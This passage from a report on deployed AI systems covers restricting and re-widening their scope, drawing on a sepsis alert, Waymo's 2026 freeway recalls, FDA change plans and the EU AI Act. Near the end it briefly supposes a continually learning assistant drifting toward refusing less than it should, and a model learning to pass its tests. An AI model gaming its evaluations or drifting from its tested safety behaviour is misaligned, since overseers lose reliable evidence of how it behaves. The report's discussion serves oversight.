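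These objections are strongest against triggers whose result is final, and much weaker against triggers that only start a quick, reversible restriction and set a date for people to review it. Staff should also be free to restrict the assistant when no trigger has gone off. Discretion is most dangerous when staff are deciding whether to lift a restriction, so the team should write down the conditions for lifting one too.

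### A hospital switches off its sepsis alert

In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital turned off an AI system that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital's AI committee, explain that COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This was concept drift, because the same symptoms now had a different likely cause.

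Nurses had complained of too many alerts, and the hospital acted between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the same system's alerts at Michigan and other hospitals. Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

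The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the count doesn't show that the alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so their remaining patients were sicker on average. That could explain the higher share, but having fewer healthy patients can't explain 410 additional alerts a day. Even accurate alerts take up staff time, and many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

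A fixed trigger would have helped only a little. Before the pandemic, the weekly share stayed at 9% or 10%. It reached 15% in the third week, counting from the week of the first case, so at best a limit of 13% would have raised the alarm about a week before the hospital acted. These averages cover all 24 hospitals, and Michigan's own figures may have differed. The nurses were nearly as fast, and they could also have noticed problems for which nobody had set a limit. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy to send such reports and telling the senders what happened as a result.

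### Where a self-driving car may drive

A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. An ODD can specify types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A driverless car that leaves its ODD has to bring itself to a safe stop, because it has no driver to take over.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities, restricted its cars several times in 2026. On 20 April, an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed but kept going. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the company narrowed its approved scope of operation the same day. It used weather controls and new maps to keep cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

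The April restriction dealt with loss of control on faster roads, but flooding can cause other problems. On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm, causing traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some operational fixes in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. A Waymo committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and the company's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. Because the restriction was quick and reversible, Waymo could take the cars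 off the freeway before it finished investigating.

Waymo paused freeway trips in May. Banning its cars only from construction zones would have been hard to enforce, because one of the faults was that the cars sometimes failed to recognise those zones. Freeways can be marked as off limits on a map. California's 2026 rules also rely on boundaries that can be drawn on a map. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local emergency officials can declare temporary zones that driverless cars must leave or avoid.

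The support assistant has no such map. Its restriction depends on the classifier, which in an earlier example recognised 90% of contract questions and mistook 5% of other requests for them. Of every 100 requests, the classifier would send 30.5 to people and leave 69.5 with the assistant, including three contract questions. The assistant's pass rate would then be 91.4% instead of 92.9%. The company could let fewer contract questions through by lowering the score at which the classifier sends a request to people, but staff would then receive more billing questions.

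### Evidence for widening the scope again

Waymo's return to freeways shows how hard it is to know whether a fix has worked. In June, the company began installing new software to help its cars recognize construction zones and slow down near them, and freeway driving resumed from 25 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that public rides returned in stages, starting in Phoenix.

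The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo made another software change. Within days, three more cars entered closed lanes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV also cited a car that had apparently tried to get past a police traffic break. The DMV changed Waymo's permit instead of withdrawing it. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

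The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its correction works, which is a better condition than a fixed waiting period or the release of new software. Waymo's problems also went beyond the original fault. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports separate recalls over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control.

Even a long test without incidents gives limited assurance about rare failures. California requires 50,000 miles of testing at each phase and a structured argument that the system is safe before a company can obtain a permit for light driverless vehicles, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. If a failure never occurs in 50,000 miles, its rate could still be as high as about one in 17,000 miles, at 95% confidence.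 The safety argument therefore has to cover rare conditions that may never come up in the test drives.

For contract questions, the support team could require the whole 95% interval for the pass rate to lie above 85% before letting the assistant answer alone again. With 150 new items, a model would have to pass at least 137. A model with a true pass rate of 90% would do this only about a third of the time, so the team would usually hold back a model that is good enough. With 600 items, the same model would need to pass at least 528, which it would do about 95% of the time. As with the OOD sets, the items have to be new to the people who fixed the model.

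The team also needs live evidence, but the restriction cut that off by stopping the assistant from answering contract questions. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a medical model in a new setting without showing its output to clinicians. The support assistant could likewise draft an answer to each contract question while a person answers the customer, and staff could grade a sample of the drafts.

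The company can then reduce supervision in stages. For example, staff might approve every contract answer before it is sent for the first 100 customers, review answers after they are sent for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

If staff find no serious mistakes among the first 100 customers, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 customers without a serious mistake, the limit is 0.6%. These limits might be acceptable for questions about notice periods but would be far too high for requests to cancel a line that a medical alarm needs. A customer count is also a weak condition by itself, because the assistant could reach 100 customers no matter how many answers staff had to correct. The team could also limit the number of corrections allowed at each stage. It should return to full review if a new kind of contract question appears, since earlier successes would be little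 evidence that the assistant can handle it.

### Changes approved in advance for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get some changes authorised in advance. To do this, the maker submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan as part of its review of the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

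Congress gave the FDA this power in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and a revised version in August 2025. The guidance is not legally binding, but it explains what the agency expects in a plan, including which data the maker will use, how it will retrain the model, what results the new version must achieve and how users will learn of the update.

A plan might allow the maker of a sepsis alert to retrain it on recent patients if the new version detects at least as many cases and raises no more false alarms. Changes must stay within the device's intended use, so the maker could not use the plan to turn the alert into a test for heart disease. The plan must also anticipate the kind of change being made. A hospital facing a new disease may need to switch the alert off first, because the approved tests may not include patients with that disease.

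The support team could write its own plan in the same format, naming the tasks that a new model may take over, the items and pass rates required for each, and the stages of review. This would make it harder to relax the requirements after an expensive new model narrowly misses them.

### Intended purpose and monitoring in the EU

The EU AI Act ties approval to a system's intended purpose, which is the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A support assistant that handles billing questions would probably not count as high-risk, but it probably would if the company used it to decide which customers could have credit.

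A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. New customer behaviour alone doesn't count, because the system hasn't changed, so a hiring tool could receive very different applications without needing a new assessment.

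The Act relies on monitoring to catch such cases. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life. If they find that a system no longer complies, they must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Organisations that use the system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these high-risk rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Because the dates may change, a company should check the current one for its type of system before it plans an assessment.

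Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had powers to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by using a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which could pose large-scale risks. Developers who sign it agree to state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for considering a model safe would no longer hold. They also agree to update their report on the model if something seriously undermines those reasons, such as new tools, a material change in use or a serious incident. They agree to update the reports on their own most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

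Under the code, an unchanged model can therefore need a new assessment because people use it differently. A product's task mix can change in three months, so the conditions for an early update matter more than the six-month schedule.

### Systems with open-ended use

Scope is much harder to define for a general assistant than for a taxi or a sepsis alert. The assistant's developer can't list every task people will give it, and users can describe a forbidden task in permitted words. People used ChatGPT for personal advice before OpenAI had made that use a focus of its testing.

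Benchmarks seldom show where a system's permitted use should end. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks, or 34%, stated which risks they left out. About 81% tested only for risks that their makers knew about and had defined in advance. A company that approves a model for every use on which it scored well may therefore approve it for situations that no benchmark covered.

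Garcia-Lorite and Merino note that SR 26-2, the 2026 US guidance on managing model risk at banks, excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. This leaves banks without detailed instructions for the systems whose uses are hardest to predict.

Limits on actions are easier to enforce than limits on topics. If the support assistant has no access to the signing system, it can't sign a contract amendment, however a customer words the request. The company can also cap refunds, require a person to approve changes to an account, or offer a new feature to only a few clients at first. Ordinary software can enforce all of these limits without interpreting the conversation.

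Such limits don't prevent bad advice. A customer can lose money by acting on a wrong answer about a liability clause, even though the assistant changed nothing itself. The company still needs to sample answers on all subjects, and it should treat an untested sensitive subject as a reason for human review.

### Systems that learn after release

So far, this report has covered models that stay the same until somebody replaces them. A system that keeps learning from its users can change after the team has tested it, even if the traffic stays the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that updates its weights whenever users accept or correct its suggestions. If users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, the assistant may gradually learn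 to refuse less, even when it should refuse.

This differs from a chatbot that looks up earlier conversations. The company can delete a stored conversation, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful behavior from a model's weights. But stored memories can still affect answers, so the Singapore institute recommends including them in the test environment.

The Oxford essay proposes limiting how far a model may move from its tested state, re-evaluating it if it goes further, and logging what it has learned. It also suggests keeping the parts of a model that make it safe separate from the parts that learn. None of these methods is mature. As of January 2026, the essay described continual learning at scale as still some way off for the most capable models, so this is mainly a problem to prepare for.

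A team that compares each version only with the previous one could miss a gradual decline, just as it could miss a slow shift in traffic. It should compare every version with the one it last approved, and keep a copy of that version to go back to. It also has to keep test conversations out of the learning process, or the model may learn to pass the tests.

Both the FDA's plans and the EU AI Act allow systems that learn after deployment. An FDA plan can cover automatic updates, and under the Act, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the first assessment. In both cases, the developer has to know beforehand what kind of change the learning will produce, which is feasible for a sepsis alert that adjusts its threshold to local patients but far harder for an assistant that learns from what its users say.
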